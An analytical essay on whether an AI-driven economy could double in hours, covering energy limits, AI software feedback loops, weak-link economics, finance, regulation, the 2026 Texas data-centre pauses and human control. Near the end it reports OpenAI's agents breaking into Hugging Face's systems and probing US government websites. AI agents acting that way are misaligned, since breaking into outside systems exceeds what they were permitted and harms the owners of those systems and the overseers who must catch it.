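Hanson forecasts that an economy of brain emulations would double 12 to 24 times. If energy use grew as fast as output, 12 doublings would require almost half the sunlight reaching Earth, and 24 would require about 2,000 times all of it. The economy could complete these doublings on Earth only if output grew much faster than energy use.

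Hanson counted doublings of output, but the room left is measured in doublings of energy, which weakens the comparison. Output and energy use probably grew at similar rates among hunters and farmers, but output can now grow faster than energy use. The next regime could also be much shorter than the past two. If it ended after three doublings, it would leave room for six more.

A faster successor could also begin without any spare energy by taking over what the old economy uses. Suppose a new kind of industry starts with a thousandth of the energy supply and doubles every six hours. In two and a half days it could take over nearly all the supply, while total energy use stayed the same. The economy as a whole would double in hours only if the new industry produced far more value from each unit of energy than the old one.

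## Whether value can double faster than matter and energy

Output could in principle double in hours without using more energy if existing machines produced more value. Software is the most likely source of such a gain, because a better program can run on existing computers as soon as someone installs it.

Copying a program takes minutes, but each copy needs a chip to run on. The number of AI workers can therefore grow only when companies make more chips or better software lets each worker run on less computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the stock of AI chips doubles every seven months. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) estimates that AI software becomes twice as efficient about every six months. Together, these trends would double the number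 of AI workers of a given ability about every three months, or about every six months if no new chips were made.

Training an AI model takes so much computing power that a company able to train one can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it on the same hardware. But the first AI systems able to do a researcher's whole job may be slow. Eth and Davidson note that if each copy needs thousands of seconds to do what a human expert does in one second, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

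### The software feedback loop

Suppose AI systems take over all research on AI software. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the software faster. But each improvement is harder to find than the last, so progress can speed up or fade.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient and the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes three papers, which the two researchers finish in a month and a half. The doublings keep getting shorter, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. If each doubling instead takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down.

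The general rule depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up if r is above 1. Past progress in image recognition suggests an r of about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for four other kinds of algorithm run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

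Eth and Davidson's rough guess is that full automation would at first cut the doubling time of AI software to a month or two. The table starts from one month and extends their rule until a doubling takes less than six hours.

| r | Next three doublings, in days | Doublings before one takes under six hours | Total gain in efficiency by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 41, 55, 74 | Never happens | None |
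| 1.4 | 25, 20, 17 | 25 | 34 million-fold |
| 3 | 19, 12, 7.6 | 11 | 2,000-fold |

If r is 3, software efficiency would double in hours after about 12 weeks. If r is 1.4, reaching that pace would take about 24 weeks and require a 34-million-fold efficiency gain on the same chips, and nobody knows whether a gain that large is possible.

Training is another obstacle, because a new generation of AI can take months to train. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software would also speed up training. But a three-month training run would have to become 360 times faster to fit into six hours, and developers cannot use the same efficiency gain both to shorten training and to train a more capable model. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this kind of delay as the time between an improvement in AI and the faster research that results from it. As with factories, a loop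 with a delay of weeks cannot plausibly double anything in hours.

Adding researchers also helps less when there is little time. In an interview with the research group Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell compares research to engineers improving an assembly line. However many engineers join, there is a limit to what they can achieve in five minutes. He adds that AI could raise this limit, since one large artificial mind might coordinate its work better than thousands of people.

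### Evidence from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether the loop is already strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating without more people or chips. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. They estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the score. They put r at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. At that value, the loop can sustain an acceleration only if those 4.5 points more than double effective research effort, so each point must raise it by at least 15%.

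The actual gain seems to be smaller. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI made them four times as productive, after the company's models had gained about 16 points. That is 9% per point, and reaching the threshold would have required them to become about twelve times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues also think the engineers' estimate was very likely too high. They therefore judge the feedback loops "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, although the loops appear to be getting stronger.

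Eth and Davidson ask what would happen after AI has taken over all the research, so this does not refute them. But an r of 1 is exactly the boundary between speeding up and slowing down, so full automation might not be enough either.

Fixed hardware may also weaken the loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that improved algorithms have helped large models more than small ones. If better algorithms need ever more computing to be useful, progress would eventually stall without new chips. But the pattern might instead have arisen because researchers were getting more hardware every year and had little reason to look for algorithms that suit fixed hardware.

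AI could also become much better at improving AI without becoming much more useful elsewhere. Software and mathematics are easy to check automatically, but most other work is not. Even if AI research sped up greatly, the effect on output would depend on how much of the economy could use the results.

### How one sector's growth affects the total

Real output measures growth after removing changes in prices. Over a short period, its growth rate g is an average of the growth rates of all sectors, weighted by their shares of spending:

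g = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + s₃g₃ + …

Suppose a sector with 1% of spending increases its real output 50-fold in a year while the rest of the economy stands still. If its share of spending stays at 1% all year, its contribution is

0.01 × ln 50 = 0.039

or about 4 percentage points. That would more than double the world's present growth rate, but the whole economy would still take about 18 years to double at that pace. For this one sector to double the whole economy, its output would have to grow by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. To double the economy every six hours, it would have to do that four times a day. A sector with half of all spending would only need to quadruple each time.

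The 1% share is an optimistic assumption. When a product becomes much cheaper, people usually buy more of it, but often not enough to keep their total spending on it from falling. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) gives the example of a pizzeria that keeps becoming more productive. Eventually its customers tire of pizza and buy hamburgers, and better ways of making pizza do little to improve how hamburgers are made.

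Spending then moves towards whatever remains hard to produce, and Baumol effects slow the whole economy. Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this argument to AI.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, try to quantify this effect by treating production as a set of tasks that all have to happen. They call these tasks "weak links" because the scarcest ones limit total output. A number σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. In the worker-and-capital formula that Erdil and Besiroglu use, σ is 1, so enough workers can make up for any shortage of machines. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, which makes every task essential.

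If a sector produces Y_j in an economy with total output Y, its share of spending is proportional to

(Y_j / Y)^((σ − 1)/σ)

When σ is 0.3, the exponent is −2.3, so a sector that doubles its output relative to the rest of the economy loses about four-fifths of its share of spending. In the earlier example, 50-fold growth would cut the sector's share from 1% to about one millionth of spending and raise total output by 0.4% instead of 4%. Even infinite growth in that sector would raise total output by only about 0.4%.

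The number of transistors in computers has grown faster than the productivity of the people who use them. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s. That is almost 27 doublings, but people are not 100 million times as productive, partly because they still have to decide what to compute.

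Jones and Tonetti also ask what would happen if AI could do some tasks in unlimited amounts. Software makes up about 2% of American output, so unlimited software would raise total output by about 2% if σ were 0.5, and by less if it were 0.3. If AI provided unlimited amounts of all the work people can do at a computer, which they count as a third of output, total output would rise by less than a fifth with σ at 0.3, or about a quarter of one doubling.

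That calculation leaves everyone else's work unchanged. If the people whose jobs disappeared could all do the remaining tasks equally well, output would rise by about 78%, still less than one doubling. The results also depend heavily on σ. If σ is 0.75, unlimited thinking would raise output 3.4-fold even if nobody changed jobs, which is not quite two doublings. To grow much further, the economy would also need to build machines to do the physical work.

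Weak links are less of a limit if automation eventually covers every task. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as computers have. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and if AI can do every task, income becomes infinite before 2060. The blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that automation will come sooner and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. At 30%, the economy would still take 2.6 years to double. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously each takes weak links.

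### When the index stops working

The 4% in the earlier example is what statisticians would get if they updated each sector's share continuously. In practice they compare one period with another, and the result depends on which prices they use. The table shows four ways of measuring the same year, with the fast sector at 1% of spending at both the beginning and the end.

| Method | Measured growth of the whole economy |
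|---|---|
| Prices from the start of the year | 49% |
| Prices from the end of the year | 1% |
| Fisher index, the geometric average of those two | 23% |
| Shares updated continuously | 4% |

The United States uses a Fisher index. In ordinary years these methods give similar answers because prices and quantities change little between periods. In an economy that doubled every six hours, output would double 120 times between monthly price surveys, and many products might appear and disappear without ever being surveyed.

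A deeper problem is that real GDP can't reliably compare economies that produce different kinds of goods. Trammell told Epoch AI that "real GDP is not a quantity", and gave the example of an economy that produces only horses. More horses make people better off up to a point, but no number of horses would give them what a middle-class American has today. A normal index doubles whenever the number of horses doubles, so with enough horses it would rank the horse economy above the modern one. An index could therefore keep doubling every few hours while people gained almost nothing.

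Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that consumers value AI chatbots at much more than the companies earn from them. Ordinary output figures leave out much of that value, so they can also understate how much value the economy produces.

### The fastest doublings today

Several quantities related to AI already double much faster than the world economy. The table gives rough doubling times, based on figures that Cunningham and colleagues or Eth and Davidson cite. Tokens are the pieces of words that a language model reads and writes.

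| Quantity | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Efficiency of training AI to play the video game Dota | 25 days |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing used to run AI coding tools, first half of 2026 | 27 days |
| Tokens a dollar buys, at a fixed level of performance | 3.6 months |
| Efficiency of AI software in general | 6 months |
| Stock of AI chips | 7 months |
| AI companies' revenue | About 7.6 months |

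Even the shortest of these is a hundred times longer than six hours, and it comes from a rough analysis of a single game over a short period. OpenAI's share grew 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less. Because a share can't exceed 100%, growth at that pace had to be temporary.

The number of tokens a dollar buys is a poor measure of how much work it buys. Recent models often perform better because they generate more reasoning before answering, which uses many more tokens for each job. The price of a finished job can therefore fall much more slowly than the price of a token, or rise when customers choose a more capable model.

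Revenue avoids that problem because it measures what customers pay. AI revenue has roughly tripled each year, so AI's share of total spending is growing. The weak-link formula predicts that a sector's share shrinks as it becomes cheap and abundant, so demand for AI does not seem close to its limit yet. But revenue that triples from a small base adds little to world product. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise their company's output by 0.8% over the next three years.

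### How much value an atom can hold

Some people think value could keep growing even if matter and energy could not. In *Limits To Growth*, a 2009 blog post, Hanson argues that there must be some limit to the value people can get from each atom. If the world economy kept doubling every fifteen years for ten thousand years, it would grow by a factor of 10^200. The galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support 10^140 people at today's standard of living, or one person 10^140 times as rich. An economy that doubled every six hours would reach the same size in five and a half months.

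Caplan objected that economics is about value, not matter. He wrote in a 2009 Econlib post that Hanson seemed oddly pessimistic for someone who thought the economy might start doubling every few days. Caplan argued that with good enough virtual reality, everyone could rule a simulated paradise, and growth could continue there forever.

Hanson answered with a hypothetical bet. Someone who has barely enough to live on and is moderately averse to risk can either have today's average income for certain, or roll 69 ten-sided dice and receive a life 10^140 times as rich if every die shows a one. If the richer life were worth that much, the person should choose the dice. Hanson thought no experience could be so good that a human would take that gamble. Caplan replied that a person who could make anything happen in virtual reality might be infinitely better off than people today. Hanson asked whether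 anyone would give up half their income for an arbitrarily small chance of such a life.

The bet is a good test of what people like us would pay for, but as Hanson conceded, someone might design creatures with stronger desires. The value an atom could hold therefore depends on whose preferences count.

Karnofsky's *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* makes a similar argument without dice. He supposes, far too generously, that the best second of someone's life was worth as much as everything the world produces in a year. A year of such seconds would be worth about 30 million times present world output. (Karnofsky writes 300 million, but a year has only about 30 million seconds.) If every atom in the galaxy were a person having such a year, the economy would be about 257 doublings larger than today's. At six hours each, those doublings would take just over two months.

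Karnofsky says he never meant this argument as a proof, and that some unknown experience might be worth more. In a comment under his earlier post, *This Can't Go On*, he agreed that the comparison with atoms was "an intuition pump rather than an airtight argument".

Both arguments concern growth over thousands of years and set only a very loose limit on a short burst. Under Karnofsky's assumption, giving each of today's eight billion people a perfect year would take about 58 doublings, or two weeks if the economy doubled every six hours. But someone would have to invent those experiences and find the computers to run them, and people would still need a year to live through them.

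## Institutions, finance and human decisions

Even if factories could copy themselves in six hours, their expansion would still depend on banks, courts, landowners and governments, most of which work at human speed. In his 1998 paper on investment, Hanson lists legal adjudication and regulatory approval among the inputs that could become bottlenecks, along with land, energy and machines.

If the economy doubled every six hours, the familiar delays in the table would have to become much shorter to take up the same share of the doubling time as they do today. The world economy now takes 22 years to double, about 32,000 times as long as six hours, so the last column divides each delay by 32,000.

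| Delay | Usual length | Doublings at six hours each | Same share of a doubling as today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling an American share trade | 1 business day | 4 | 2.7 seconds |
| A two-week pause | 14 days | 56 | 38 seconds |
| Answering a lawsuit in an American federal court | 21 days | 84 | 56 seconds |
| Paying a standard invoice | 30 days | 120 | 81 seconds |
| Paying quarterly tax | 3 months | 365 | 4 minutes |

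Most of these counts extend beyond the point where growth would have to stop. Energy use on Earth could double only about nine times, which would take just over two days. The economy would then be about 500 times as large, and a 30-day invoice issued at the start would not be due for another four weeks.

### Credit at 12% an hour

If machines double every six hours, anyone who lends one out gives up growth of 12.2% an hour and will want at least that much interest. A borrower who took 100 machines for a day would have to return 1,600. Suppliers today often give a 2% discount to customers who pay a few weeks early, but at 12.2% an hour, the same discount would be fair for paying ten minutes early.

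Interest rates on dollar loans could be much lower. If total spending stayed the same while the number of machines doubled every six hours, the price of a machine would halve every six hours, and a dollar kept for a day would buy 16 times as many machines. Lenders could then charge almost no interest in dollars, and a late payment would cost the supplier little on average. But small errors in predicting growth would lead to large errors in predicting prices. If two companies expected output to double every six hours and it took seven, machines would cost more than twice what they expected after two days.

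Computers could run most of this system. Payment systems in several countries already move money between bank accounts in seconds. Share trades take a day to settle largely because banks use the time to cancel out opposing trades and find the cash for the rest. Immediate settlement is possible, but buyers would need the full amount ready for every trade.

Faster payments alone would not create fast growth. When a reader of the 1998 paper suggested that digital money might set off explosive growth, Hanson answered that it was probably far from sufficient. He thought regulation, rather than poor forms of money, blocked most new markets.

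Companies could also avoid much of the problem by selling shares instead of borrowing. An investor who owns a tenth of a group of machines, and a tenth of every machine they make, keeps the same share however fast the group grows. Nobody has to set an interest rate or predict next week's prices, but someone still has to enforce the investor's claim.

### Courts, taxes and land

A court that took a year to decide who owned a machine could still award the winner the right share of the machines descended from it, if someone had tracked them. But it could not stop the loser from using them in the meantime. Judges can issue emergency orders within hours, during which the economy would double only once or twice, and companies could agree in advance to let software settle routine disputes in seconds. Other legal delays give people time to find a lawyer, read the evidence or object, and faster computers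 do not help people do those things in a minute.

Late tax payments would shrink relative to the economy, as late invoices would. If a government took 30% of output but spent the money a day later at unchanged prices, it could buy less than 2% of current output, because the economy would by then be 16 times as large. Automatic deductions from every payment would solve this, as would giving the government a share of the machines.

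Land is harder to acquire. An economy that runs on solar panels and doubles their area every six hours needs as much new land in its last doubling as in all the earlier ones combined. Builders could buy options on land years in advance, but they would need them over a large part of the planet. Some owners would refuse to sell, and legally forcing them to sell takes hearings and, in many places, a vote.

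Payments, standard loans, tax collection and simple contract disputes could therefore run at machine speed. Juries, voters, legislatures and landowners would still decide at human speed, although they could make some of their decisions before the growth began.

### Growth limited by patience or by wealth

How fast an economy grows also depends on how much its owners choose to save. Hanson distinguishes a slow mode of growth, which human patience limits, from a fast mode, which the world's wealth limits. His model rests on four equations:

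r = p + a × g

A = A(s)

r = i × A

g + n = s × A

Here r is the return investors demand, p is the rate at which they discount the future, and g is growth in consumption per head. The number a measures how much less an extra dollar means to people as they get richer. A is the total return on the least attractive project that anyone funds, i is the part of that return the investor keeps, n is population growth, and s is the share of the world's capital used to make more capital. Capital includes skills, so s is higher than the saving rates in official statistics. In the second equation, technology determines how A depends on how much people save.

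The table uses Hanson's values of 3% for p, 1 for a and 1.4% for n. He sets i at a half, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary.

| Total return A, per year | Growth per head g, per year | Share saved s |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 34% |
| 100% | 47% | 48% |
| 1,000% | 497% | 50% |

The top row roughly describes the world in 1995. In this slow mode, people respond to a better set of projects mainly by saving more. By the second row, the saving rate is close to its ceiling of one half, and from then on growth rises almost in proportion to the return. Impatience also hardly matters by that point, because its rate of 3% a year is tiny compared with what investors earn.

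In Hanson's model, this fast mode is possible only if investment on balance benefits people other than the investors, for example because they can copy new technology. An economy that grew mainly by building weapons or seizing resources might not meet that condition.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied that the model might not hold after such a large change, because property rights might become impossible to enforce and there might no longer be many competing owners. Hanson answered that weaker property rights would change the numbers in the model, perhaps dramatically, without making it invalid, and that he was fairly confident many competitors would remain. Bostrom also suggested that people save more than they did in 1750 partly because a monarch is less likely to take their savings. If that is right, fear of seizure could hold down investment in a fast-growing economy.

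### The Ramsey rule

How much of its output a nation should invest is one of the questions that Frank Ramsey made precise in 1928, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* explains. For an economy in which machines can do all the work, the answer takes a simple form:

g = (r − ρ) / η

Here r is the growth rate if people reinvest everything, ρ is the rate at which they discount the future, and η is the same quantity as Hanson's a. The equation is Hanson's first, rearranged. People choose slower growth if they discount the future heavily or if extra consumption quickly loses its value to them.

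Estimates of η range from about 1 to 2, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, and a survey of more than 200 economists found an average of 1.35. With η at about 1.5 and ρ at about 10% a year, the rule reproduces Binder's doubling times of 15 to 26 months for an automated economy that consumes part of its output. Such an economy would save 55% to 60% of its output.

Replacing the rule with a fixed share gives similar results. In the August essay, Binder calculates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. The goods and services reaching people would double just as often, so people would not live poorly for long despite saving heavily.

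Ordinary impatience cannot rule out doubling in hours, because a discount rate of 10% a year is negligible over six hours. If full reinvestment would double the economy in six hours, the rule gives a doubling time of nine hours when η is 1.5 and twelve when it is 2. Even a 1% chance every hour of losing everything would lower the chosen growth rate by only about 9%, because full reinvestment gives a continuous growth rate of 11.6% an hour.

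Ramsey's rule is a poor prediction of what people would do. It describes the choice of a single planner, and with Ramsey's own numbers it gives a saving rate of about 60%, far more than nearly any country saves. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could raise saving by making investment more profitable and moving wealth to people who save a lot. AI could also lower saving, since people who expect to be rich soon may want to spend some of that wealth now.

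The rule also assumes that people can keep enjoying more. A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* asks who would be "buying a car every other day" if the economy doubled every month. The reader argues that as long as humans stay in control, how quickly they want more things should limit growth. Another reader replies that automated factories can expand without human customers, and that arms races and attempts to remake the world have no natural limit. The first reader accepts that such growth is possible but doubts that it would follow from the economy we have now.

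### Whether competition defeats restraint

Binder's answer to doubts about saving is that competition would force people to invest. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, two countries start at equal size with a maximum growth rate of 0.80 a year. One reinvests everything and the other reinvests half. After two years, the ratio of their sizes is

e^(0.80 × (1 − 0.5) × 2) = e^0.8 = 2.2

If full reinvestment doubled an economy every six hours, the same difference in saving would make one country four times as large as the other after a day and 16 times as large after two. The research organisation RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that reinvestment keeps widening until rivals can no longer catch up through policy changes or market competition alone. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether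 a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined, and why authoritarian governments might have an advantage in such a race.

The calculation assumes that neither country responds to the other for two years, but the slower one could stop selling its rival minerals or chips, negotiate a limit on growth, or attack. It would still be almost half as large as its rival. If it had reinvested half of its output and spent the other half on weapons, it might be much better armed, because a country that reinvests everything would have built only factories. Solar panels spread over open land would also be hard to defend.

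If the economy doubled every six hours, governments would have very little time to act, so they would have to reach an agreement before the growth started. Each would have reason to fear that another was about to start it. That fear could lead to a race, an early attack, or a strict treaty with inspections. Binder's example shows that a country loses by holding back alone, but not that countries could never hold back together.

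### Regulation as a brake

Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine arguments against explosive growth, and regulation is one of those they take seriously. Governments could restrict the largest AI training runs, which are hard to hide because they use so much computing power, or use copyright law to limit training data. They could also require human supervision in hospitals and courtrooms, which would keep some tasks from being fully automated, creating an artificial bottleneck.

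Erdil and Besiroglu nevertheless judge it "unlikely" that regulation will block explosive growth. In computer vision, better algorithms were halving the computing needed for a given result every 9 to 16 months, so a limit on large training runs would become less effective over time. The human brain shows that human-level intelligence can in principle run on very little energy, and monitoring such small systems would require surveillance on a scale no government has attempted. They expect controls on AI to resemble nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect, more than the regulation of nuclear power stations.

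Their historical example is England's attempt to keep the Industrial Revolution to itself by banning skilled workers from emigrating and companies from exporting machinery. People smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints from the 1780s to the 1840s, until the government gave up and repealed the bans. This is good evidence that a valuable technology eventually spreads. But sixty years is a long time, and England was trying to keep a technology from foreigners while using it freely at home.

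Binder argues that even a broad ban would fail because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere. If one American state banned the robots, another would take the profits. If the United States and China both agreed to stop, they would still have to prevent every other country from starting, and Binder writes that "someone would say yes." Moorhouse lists the instability of restraint that keeps growth low among the subjects of the interview with Binder.

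These arguments are about whether growth happens eventually, but regulation could slow growth even if it cannot prevent it. A single pause only postpones growth, whereas requiring a permit for every new batch of machines acts like a production lag. By the lag equation, machines that could otherwise double in six hours would double every 3.6 days if each batch had to wait two weeks for approval, and about every 19 days if the wait were four months. Regulators could avoid this effect by approving a design once and allowing unlimited copies, but few governments let companies build power plants or factories that way.

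### Pauses in 2026

Texas, which had been trying to attract data centres, stopped connecting them to its main electricity grid on 3 August 2026. Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of their finances, ownership, and use of power and water, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). Large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and about 90% of the requests came from data centres. Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that state regulators had earlier asked 377 data-centre companies about their water and power use, and only 28 replied.

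Institutions can evidently choose to work more slowly than they are able to. In September, Abbott also halted environmental permits, but campaigners then noticed that some construction permits were still going through. The state's environmental agency suspended those permits, shut down its automated filing system and made companies apply on paper, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

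The agency was issuing permits again by 16 November, eight weeks after the order. But National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reported no public sign by 28 November that the grid pause had ended. A pause of that length, 117 days, would span 468 doublings at six hours each. The grid operator's reports were not due until 10 December. Abbott lost his bid for re-election during the pause. His successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised an immediate moratorium until lawmakers pass stricter rules, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

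The pause stopped much less than 474 gigawatts of building. When the grid operator sorted the requests in September, it conditionally placed only 66 gigawatts in its top tier and excluded 302 from its first study, according to National Law Review. Data centres with their own generators did not need a grid connection, and IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* describes private gas generators as the remaining way around the pause. About 50 counties lie outside the main grid and may also have been unaffected by the pause, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). The article advised lenders to allow for open-ended delays.

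The evidence is mixed for Binder's prediction that projects would move to a more welcoming state. Companies had ways around the Texas order. But New York had already begun a year-long halt in July, and a headline beside DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* reports a September vote in Loudoun County, Virginia, to pause new applications. Several places were holding back at once, mostly because of worries about bills, water, noise and the grid. The possible profits at the time were far smaller than those of a fully automated economy.

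OpenAI also paused some of its own training after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. In September OpenAI paused training again after agents probed American government websites, and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026).

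A company in a fierce race can therefore stop voluntarily, at least for a while. But the stock of AI chips takes seven months to double, about fifteen times as long as OpenAI's two-week pause, so OpenAI risked losing little ground. In an economy that doubled every six hours, a rival could use up all the room on Earth in just over two days, so a two-week pause would be far harder to choose and far more important.

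### Human control and ownership

If people have to approve each expansion, it seems the economy could not double in hours. With a doubling time of six hours, it would more than double during a night's sleep. Managers could work in shifts, but their number would not grow with the economy, so after nine doublings each decision would have to cover about 500 times as much industry. People would either slow the growth down or stop making most of the decisions.

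An economy that serves people also has to find out what they want. A reader commenting on the Forethought interview points out that a very capable AI could work out how much wood and labour a table needs without using market prices. Learning how much each person would pay for the table, or want for a day's work, could be much harder, though an economy in which machines built only more machines would not need this information.

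A machine-run economy could therefore avoid most human delays, and people might still own it. They could set a budget, a territory and conditions for stopping, then let the machines work without further approval. They would keep some control only if the stopping conditions took effect automatically, because the economy would double several more times before people could investigate a problem and agree on a response. For example, OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible for that month's break-in, a week after the attack had ended, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). An economy that doubled every six hours would double 28 times in a week.

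People might permit an economy that doubles in hours because of what it could give them. Binder estimates that bringing everyone up to the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or a little over three doublings. That would take about 20 hours at six hours per doubling, and less than two years at six months per doubling, Binder's estimate for known methods. Most people would gain little from getting there in a day instead of two years, and they would have to accept enormous changes to the land around them with almost no time to object. Governments afraid of a rival have a much stronger reason to want the faster growth.

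Those governments might also need their citizens less. Binder argues that rulers have had to listen to people partly because they needed taxpayers and soldiers, and that full automation "could make every state a petrostate". Public opposition slowed data centres in Texas, where voters could remove the governor, but it would do less to slow a government that got its income and its army from machines.

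Ownership would be no safer than the institutions that enforced it. One reader discussing *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares people in a machine economy to the native animals on a planet where someone else is building factories. The builders might trade with the animals for the resources they occupy, but they could also trick, displace or kill them, and output would grow either way. Hanson expects many competing owners to remain, which would offer some protection because owners who depend on property rights have a reason to defend them. However, this would protect people only if they were still among the owners whom the others need.
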